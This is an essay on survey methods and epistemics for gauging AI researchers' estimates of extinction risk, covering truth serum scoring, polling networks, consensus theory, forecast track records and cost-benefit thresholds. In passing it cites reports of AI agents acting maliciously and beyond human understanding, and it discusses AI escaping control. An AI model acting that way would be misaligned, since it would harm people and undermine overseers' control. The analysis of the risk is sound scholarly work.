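A **list experiment** can hide individual answers even from the organisers. A random half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only *how many* they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company should stop training more powerful models". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.45, then about 35% agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell how a particular person answered it unless that person agrees with all five statements or none,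 so the organisers should choose four harmless statements that hardly anyone would agree with all or none of.

This protection greatly reduces precision. With 1,000 people in each half, the 35% would typically have a margin of error of about nine points, compared with two for a direct question to all 2,000. An AI company with 300 willing respondents is too small for the method. The method also works only with yes-or-no statements, so it can't produce a median probability.

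The NLP Community Metasurvey used a third method. For each statement, respondents said whether they agreed and then guessed what share of the target group would agree, choosing from five bands. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also expected an even split on whether the field should pay more attention to neighbouring sciences, but 82% thought it should.

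People find it easier to predict what "others" think than to admit to an unpopular view, so their predictions can hint at opinions they are hiding. But researchers overestimated support for scaling by 30 points, on a subject few had much reason to lie about. If 10% of a company's staff call for a halt and predict that 40% of their colleagues would, they may be wrong about their colleagues. The respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

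Asking respondents to predict their colleagues' answers is more useful for finding out whether experts misjudge each other's views. If 40% of academics gave extinction at least a 10% chance but believed that only 10% of their colleagues did, many of that 40% would be keeping quiet for no good reason. A survey could quickly correct their mistaken belief.

### Paying people for honesty

Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy, which is impossible for extinction. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check, which he called the **Bayesian truth serum**. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will be distributed. The serum then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Leaving out some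 detail, the score for an answer is

log (share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted on average).

(The average here is a geometric mean.) Respondents earn a second score for accurate predictions.

The scaling question shows how the scoring works. 17% of respondents agreed, against a predicted 47%, so "agree" would score about log(17/47) = −1.0. "Disagree" would score about log(83/53) = +0.45, so the payment would have gone to those who disagreed.

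Respondents do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who privately thinks extinction is likely will usually expect more colleagues to agree with her than a sceptic would. She therefore thinks the average prediction of how many agree is too low, and that her real opinion is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted.

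*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the strong assumptions that the proof needs. Respondents must start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and these beliefs must treat all respondents alike. Their opinions must be independent of one another once the overall distribution is fixed, and the group must be large. AI researchers probably violate at least two of these conditions. A worried engineer at Anthropic and a sceptical professor start with very different ideas of what most researchers think, and people who work together influence each other.

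*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to training language models, notes that Prelec found two situations in which the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero. One is when people already know how common each answer is, and the AI Impacts figures have been in the news for years. The other is when people give the same answer for different reasons, as AI researchers clearly do. The serum is also made for questions with a few fixed answers, so a survey would have to offer bands such as "below 1%" and "1% to 10%".

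There is some evidence that Bayesian truth serum works in practice. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* reports that it measurably improved honesty in online surveys where the honest distribution of answers was known. In a survey of about 2,000 American psychologists about their own research practices, some were told that a charity donation depended on their truthfulness, as scored by the serum. Of these, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of those without the incentive. For most of the other practices, the difference was small. The psychologists were not shown the scoring details, so the effect may come from believing that a formula can detect lies.

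I would ask everyone to predict how others will answer, which takes a minute, but offer the Bayesian truth serum's payments only to a random half of company staff. If the two halves' answers matched, that would be mild evidence that staff already say what they think. But the payments can't make anyone's estimate of extinction risk more accurate, because they reward sincere answers whether or not they are correct.

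### A standing network for polling scientists

For each new survey, researchers have to find respondents again and persuade them to answer. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a permanent network designed to avoid this. At each participating institution, a local academic sends the scientists there a very short email with a link to a "10 second survey", which has one statement and a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

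In June 2023 the team tested the network by asking 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9%, more than double that of AI Impacts. The rate was above 55% at four institutions. Only 0.3% of the scientists opted out of future surveys. The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists.

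We can't tell how much of this success came from the local emails and how much from the survey's brevity. In a later survey of astrobiologists, Peter Vickers sent every invitation himself and 44.6% answered, so an invitation from a colleague may matter less than a promise that the survey takes ten seconds. Astrobiologists may also have been keener to answer because the survey was about their own field.

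Overall, 93.2% agreed with the statement about COVID-19. Agreement was 95.2% halfway through, so only about 89% of later respondents agreed. If the scientists who never answered agreed at the same rate as these late respondents, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%. This difference hardly matters for a well-established fact, but the gap between early and late answers could be much larger on extinction risk, so every survey should report it.

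The pilot also showed that agreement can depend heavily on how a statement is worded. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed. When the team returned with a Spanish version of the statement that replaced "beyond reasonable doubt" with "scientific evidence shows us", more than 99% did. Vickers and colleagues recommend treating the 93% as a baseline for strong agreement when using this method, instead of expecting 100%.

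The organisers would have to add computer scientists before using the network for AI, because the pilot covered only physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences. It also left out scientists in industry, whose email addresses are seldom public, and this would be a serious gap in a study of extinction risk.

A ten-second survey can still measure probabilities if different people see different statements. The organisers could show each scientist one version of "The probability that AI causes the death of all humans by 2100 is at least X", with X chosen at random from 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. If 70% agreed with the 1% version and 30% with the 10% version, the median estimate would lie between 1% and 10%. With 1,600 answers, each share would have a margin of error of about five points. The scientists wouldn't have to come up with a number themselves, though the choice of thresholds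 might influence their answers.

The network also has a useful rule for anonymity. It records only each voter's institution and broad field, and leaves out any combination with fewer than ten scientists. When the survey closes, the team deletes the codes that show who has voted. A study with a follow-up would have to keep these codes until the follow-up ended.

### Could NeurIPS lead a consensus?

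Surveys record experts' opinions as they are, while other methods try to bring experts closer together. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has plenty of ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but no established process for forming a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and it is one of the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. Bommasani proposes testing three things there: a permanent working group, a special track for papers that help to build consensus, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

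One objection is that NeurIPS should stay out of politics, and another is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that the conference already publishes work on policy, that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. The suggested topics are deliberately narrow, such as which safety tests are reliable and how regulators should decide which AI models their rules cover.

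The proposal suits questions like these, but it would work much less well for the probability of extinction. It is modeled on the UN climate panel (IPCC), and Bommasani mentions a criticism of that panel, that seeking consensus can lead a group to play down extreme outcomes because members can agree more easily on expected ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A working group under pressure to agree might settle on a sentence that hides the disagreement a survey should measure.

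The conference's ties to industry are another problem. AI companies fund much of NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage these ties in much the same way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But it can't step aside from its main sponsors the way a reviewer can step aside from a paper. At a minimum, the working group would need separate funding and a public register of its members' interests.

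The debates could produce useful data with a small change. Audiences at debates on extinction are self-selected, as the Harvard audience was. NeurIPS could instead survey a random sample of everyone registered, reserve seats at the debate for a random half of that sample, and survey the whole sample again afterwards. Comparing the two halves would show how hearing both sides affects opinion.

### How committees word disagreement

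The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio led the 2025 edition, which had 96 expert contributors and the backing of 30 countries. Its main purpose is to summarise evidence, and it describes disagreement in words. For example, the 2025 edition said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

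That is a fair description of the field, but a reader can't tell whether "some" means three experts or fifty. The report is more informative where people agree on a method. Bommasani quotes its finding of a "high-level consensus" that the risk from open AI models should be judged by how much they add to existing dangers. The experts disagreed about how large that added risk is.

In IPCC reports, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. These definitions are clearer than "some experts", but the scale is too coarse at low probabilities for extinction risk. Estimates of 0.9% and one in a million would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 9,000 times the second. A scale for extinction risk would need several steps below 1%.

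An easier fix would be to have every committee member answer the five questions in the table above privately before drafting begins. The report could print the spread of answers in an appendix next to the agreed text. Since governments nominate some of the members, these answers wouldn't represent the field, but readers would at least know what answers the word "some" summarized.

### A checklist for any reported figure

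- **Outcome:** Does the number cover only the death of all humans, or also disempowerment and smaller disasters?
- **Period and condition:** By what date, and assuming what about future AI?
- **People:** Who was on the list, how many answered, and did the invitation mention danger?
- **Missing answers:** Did anyone follow up the non-respondents, or compare early answers with late ones?
- **Summary:** Is it a median, a mean or a share above some threshold, and where did the "don't knows" go?
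- **Wording:** What did the same people, or a random half of them, say when the question or scale changed?
- **Interests:** Who paid, who wrote the questions, and what could the respondents gain or lose by answering honestly?
- **Data:** Could a hostile reader recalculate the figure?

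## What would agreement entitle anyone to believe?

Suppose a well-run survey found that 95% of AI researchers put the probability of extinction above 1%. We would know what researchers think but would still have to decide whether to believe them. Their agreement is good evidence only if they would have been unlikely to agree if the claim were false.

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats agreement as something to explain. If the best explanation is that the experts know something, we can reasonably defer to them. But they may also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they decided to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists published a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public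 couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each to a greater or lesser degree:

- The experts share standards of evidence and agree on what they are agreeing about.
- Varied lines of evidence all seem to support the same conclusion.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, so no common interest or background explains their agreement.

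### Does concern about AI extinction meet the conditions?

People can agree on a text without agreeing on its meaning. Miller gives the example of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one scholar, delegates there agreed partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to interpretation. The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" has a milder form of this problem, which better wording could fix.

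Researchers have no accepted method for turning evidence about AI into a probability of extinction, and this is harder to fix. The two sides in the eight-week collaboration couldn't agree on how much to trust theoretical arguments. Two researchers who both answer 5% may each reject the method the other used.

Miller accepts that a consensus can be "accidental", meaning that people arrive at the same belief separately and for their own reasons. The standard example is agreement among people who answer a poll. Miller doesn't count this as knowledge, because a pollster can change the result by paraphrasing the question. Taken strictly, this view implies that no survey of AI researchers could produce a consensus worth deferring to. The objection doesn't apply to climate surveys, because climate scientists already shared their physics and data, so the surveys only measured an agreement that had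 formed in other ways.

The evidence about AI is varied, but much of it concerns narrower claims than extinction. Axios reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously and beyond human understanding, and that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. Neither point gives a probability for later systems. Experts base their forecasts on the same tests and arguments, so the forecasts aren't separate evidence. Miller also requires that the group not ignore evidence on the other side, and sceptics have some, such as how hard it would be to kill every human. The second condition therefore holds fairly well for the claim that people can't yet control AI agents reliably, but not for any particular estimate of extinction risk.

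Miller explains the need for diversity with an imaginary case. Several kinds of study find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and you then learn that tobacco companies supported every one of them. The studies still agree, but the funding now explains their agreement better than the truth of their conclusion does. Concern about AI meets the diversity requirement better than it meets the others. Grace reports that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was at least 5% among those who had studied in the United States, in Europe and in Asia alike. Both academics and company staff are worried. Still, nearly all of these people are machine-learning researchers, and about nine in ten are men.

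Even a diverse group can agree for bad reasons. According to Miller, the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that scientists have often reached a consensus because unrelated biases happened to push them the same way. Miller illustrates this with stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed on excess acid for about thirty years. A prominent scientist had published work that seemed to refute the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also had little reason to prefer one course of antibiotics to years of patented antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

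The commercial and professional interests around AI could line up like this too, in favour of either alarm or calm.

Solomon thinks scientists should keep disagreeing as long as rival theories each have some empirical success, such as correct predictions or experiments that work. Nobody has an empirical success on extinction itself, but forecasts of fast AI progress have done well lately, and people who expect society to cope can point to all of human history so far. By her standard, a committee that persuaded everyone to accept a single number would do harm.

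The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that a claim deserves trust when a diverse community has tried hard to find fault with it. Many people have criticized arguments about AI extinction, but much of the debate happens on blogs and podcasts, where nobody has to answer objections before publishing. Outsiders also can't examine the unreleased models that matter most.

### A majority of 101 experts

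In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically why independent judgments are valuable. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judges it independently of the others. A majority of 11 experts is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 21 of the 101 simply adopt the view of one author, who is also right 60% of the time. If the author is right, the majority almost certainly is too. If the author is wrong, 51 of the other 80 experts have to be right to outvote the followers and the rest, which happens about 28% of the time. The majority's chance of being right is therefore

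0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

| Group of 101 experts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| The same, but 21 follow one author | 71% |
| The same, but 51 or more follow one author | 60% |
| All judge separately, but a common bias makes each right only 40% of the time | 2% |

The last row shows that size makes things worse when most people are more likely to be wrong than right.

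Averaging probability estimates has the same weakness as counting yes-or-no votes. If the errors of *n* people have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging their answers reduces error about as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, their average would be about as accurate as the average of 10 independent answers.

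Nobody has measured this correlation for AI risk, but there are good reasons to think it isn't zero. Safety researchers tend to read the same essays, work for a handful of employers and argue on the same forums. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when individual forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2025, three researchers at one organisation, AI Futures, moved their dates later, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier. They may have reacted sensibly to the same news. But the post also describes its author guessing how other people will soon revise their forecasts and treating this as a reason to revise now. That may be wise for one person, but when many people do it, their forecasts contain less information than their number suggests.

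Some discussion among experts is better than complete isolation. Miller points out that people catch each other's mistakes by talking, and that large groups can divide up the work. An expert's agreement still adds some evidence if they checked the argument they heard and would have rejected a bad one, but almost none if they are repeating it because a respected colleague believes it. The two cases look the same in a survey.

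### What happened to the forecasts that we can check?

Experts can also earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament. Four concerned AI milestones, and both groups had thought the eventual results unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
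|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are closer to one big surprise than to four, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying each column would make the specialists come out about 65 times better, but that would treat the results as four separate tests.

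The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

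The AI Impacts respondents' forecasts looked accurate at first. Levermore (2023) checked 32 forecasts from the 2016 survey and judged that respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and that ten were. The forecasts would have scored worse if every predicted date had been 1.5 times closer or further away. AI had advanced faster than expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

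In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the combined forecast gave an even chance of this within 27 years. Three years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the Millennium problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

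The Riemann proof isn't a perfect match for a forecast about what AI can do, because Alpöge worked with the model. An even chance within 27 years also allows some chance within the first three years. But these results strongly suggest that progress has been much faster than most respondents expected.

Revisions to forecasts support the same conclusion. The date by which AI Impacts respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023. Between the first two surveys, Zhang and colleagues went back to 49 people from the 2016 survey and found that their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

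In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported newer dates from its standing panel. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date to roughly the late 2050s.

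Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts had expected it in 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the group more surprised by AI progress seems to have changed its forecast much more.

The panel probably still underestimated the pace of AI progress in the spring of 2026. Its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the research group METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

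When forecasts of AI capabilities since 2022 have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated progress. This is a reason to distrust people whose low estimates of extinction risk depend on AI being far away. Faster progress also leaves less time to make AI safe. But this doesn't mean everyone's estimate is too low, because extinction also requires AI to escape control, be able to kill everyone and overcome people's attempts to stop it. Mathematics tests provide very little evidence about any of these. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof marks the beginning of superintelligence, but even if it does, the proof isn't evidence about whether people will be able to control what comes next.

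The tournament's data support this caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. People can also come to expect AI to matter more without becoming pessimistic about it. In the institute's panel, both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance since 2025, yet 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

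### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as scientists do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment backed by a track record, and they think no record could be long enough.

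Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing which forecaster is better under a standard scoring rule. Someone who habitually says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore keep an excellent record.

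This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they agree exactly on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A thousand such questions would be a lot of work, but they could show who exaggerates rare risks in general. They couldn't show whether skill at judging those risks carries over to AI, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger part of the argument.

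Narayanan and Kapoor add that combining forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias, and they suspect that these forecasters overestimate the risk. In their view, people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. The first reason is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the tournament, in which superforecasters gave far lower estimates than AI specialists.

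Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument, that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. People also interpret these probabilities very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

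Grace is right that policy depends on guesses about the future in any case, and Narayanan and Kapoor make one themselves. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably *increase* the risk, but that forecast is supported by no more past cases than the forecasts they criticise. One of their readers made this objection and added that if a policy should do good even when the risk is negligible, it should also do good when the risk is high.

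But Grace's point doesn't show that a survey's median is a good guess. An official might learn more by asking experts for their reasons and for evidence about particular failures than by asking them for a percentage.

Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, we can estimate the danger if nobody acts and compare it with the danger under the policy. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% has assumed an unknown amount of safety work. Another may say 0.1% because they expect governments to adopt the policy under discussion.

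### How much agreement is enough?

A few sincere signatures on an open letter are enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction. Whether the signers influenced one another hardly matters, because the claim is only about what researchers think.

Deciding to investigate the danger takes more than a few qualified supporters, since almost any strange idea has those. A government should want a substantial minority of experts, spread across employers and countries, with reasons that other people can test. The risk from AI probably meets this standard, since about 18% of the field would be worried even if the 2023 survey had a strong response bias. Consensus isn't necessary for this decision, and disagreement can strengthen the case for research because the results are more likely to change somebody's mind.

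A cost-benefit calculation can demand far more agreement, depending on the cost. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is, and we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Preventing extinction is then worth $8,000 trillion, and the measure is worthwhile if

probability of extinction × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion > cost.

A testing programme that costs $10 billion would be worthwhile at any probability of extinction above 1 in 80,000, while a long halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion would require a probability above 1.25%. The tournament's specialists gave a median of 3% and its superforecasters 0.38%, so the two groups should both support the programme but disagree about the halt. To calculate whether a halt is worthwhile, experts would have to agree to within a factor of two or three, using methods they all accept. They are far from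 agreeing that closely. Even the middle half of the AI specialists' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A small probability can justify a cheap measure even if experts disagree about how small it is, as long as nearly all of them put it above the break-even point. The median sceptic in the eight-week collaboration ended with an estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, almost a hundred times the break-even point for the testing programme. The most extreme sceptic would still reject the programme, because their estimate of 0.0001% is below that point.

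Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. The comparison is fair when people count everyone who might ever live, but less fair when they count only people alive today, because the argument then fails below a specific probability.

The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is a bigger weakness. If the measure had no effect, no probability of extinction would justify it, and if it raised the risk, the stakes would count against it. Grace's team asked researchers how large the risk is, and even unanimous answers wouldn't show whether a particular measure would reduce it.
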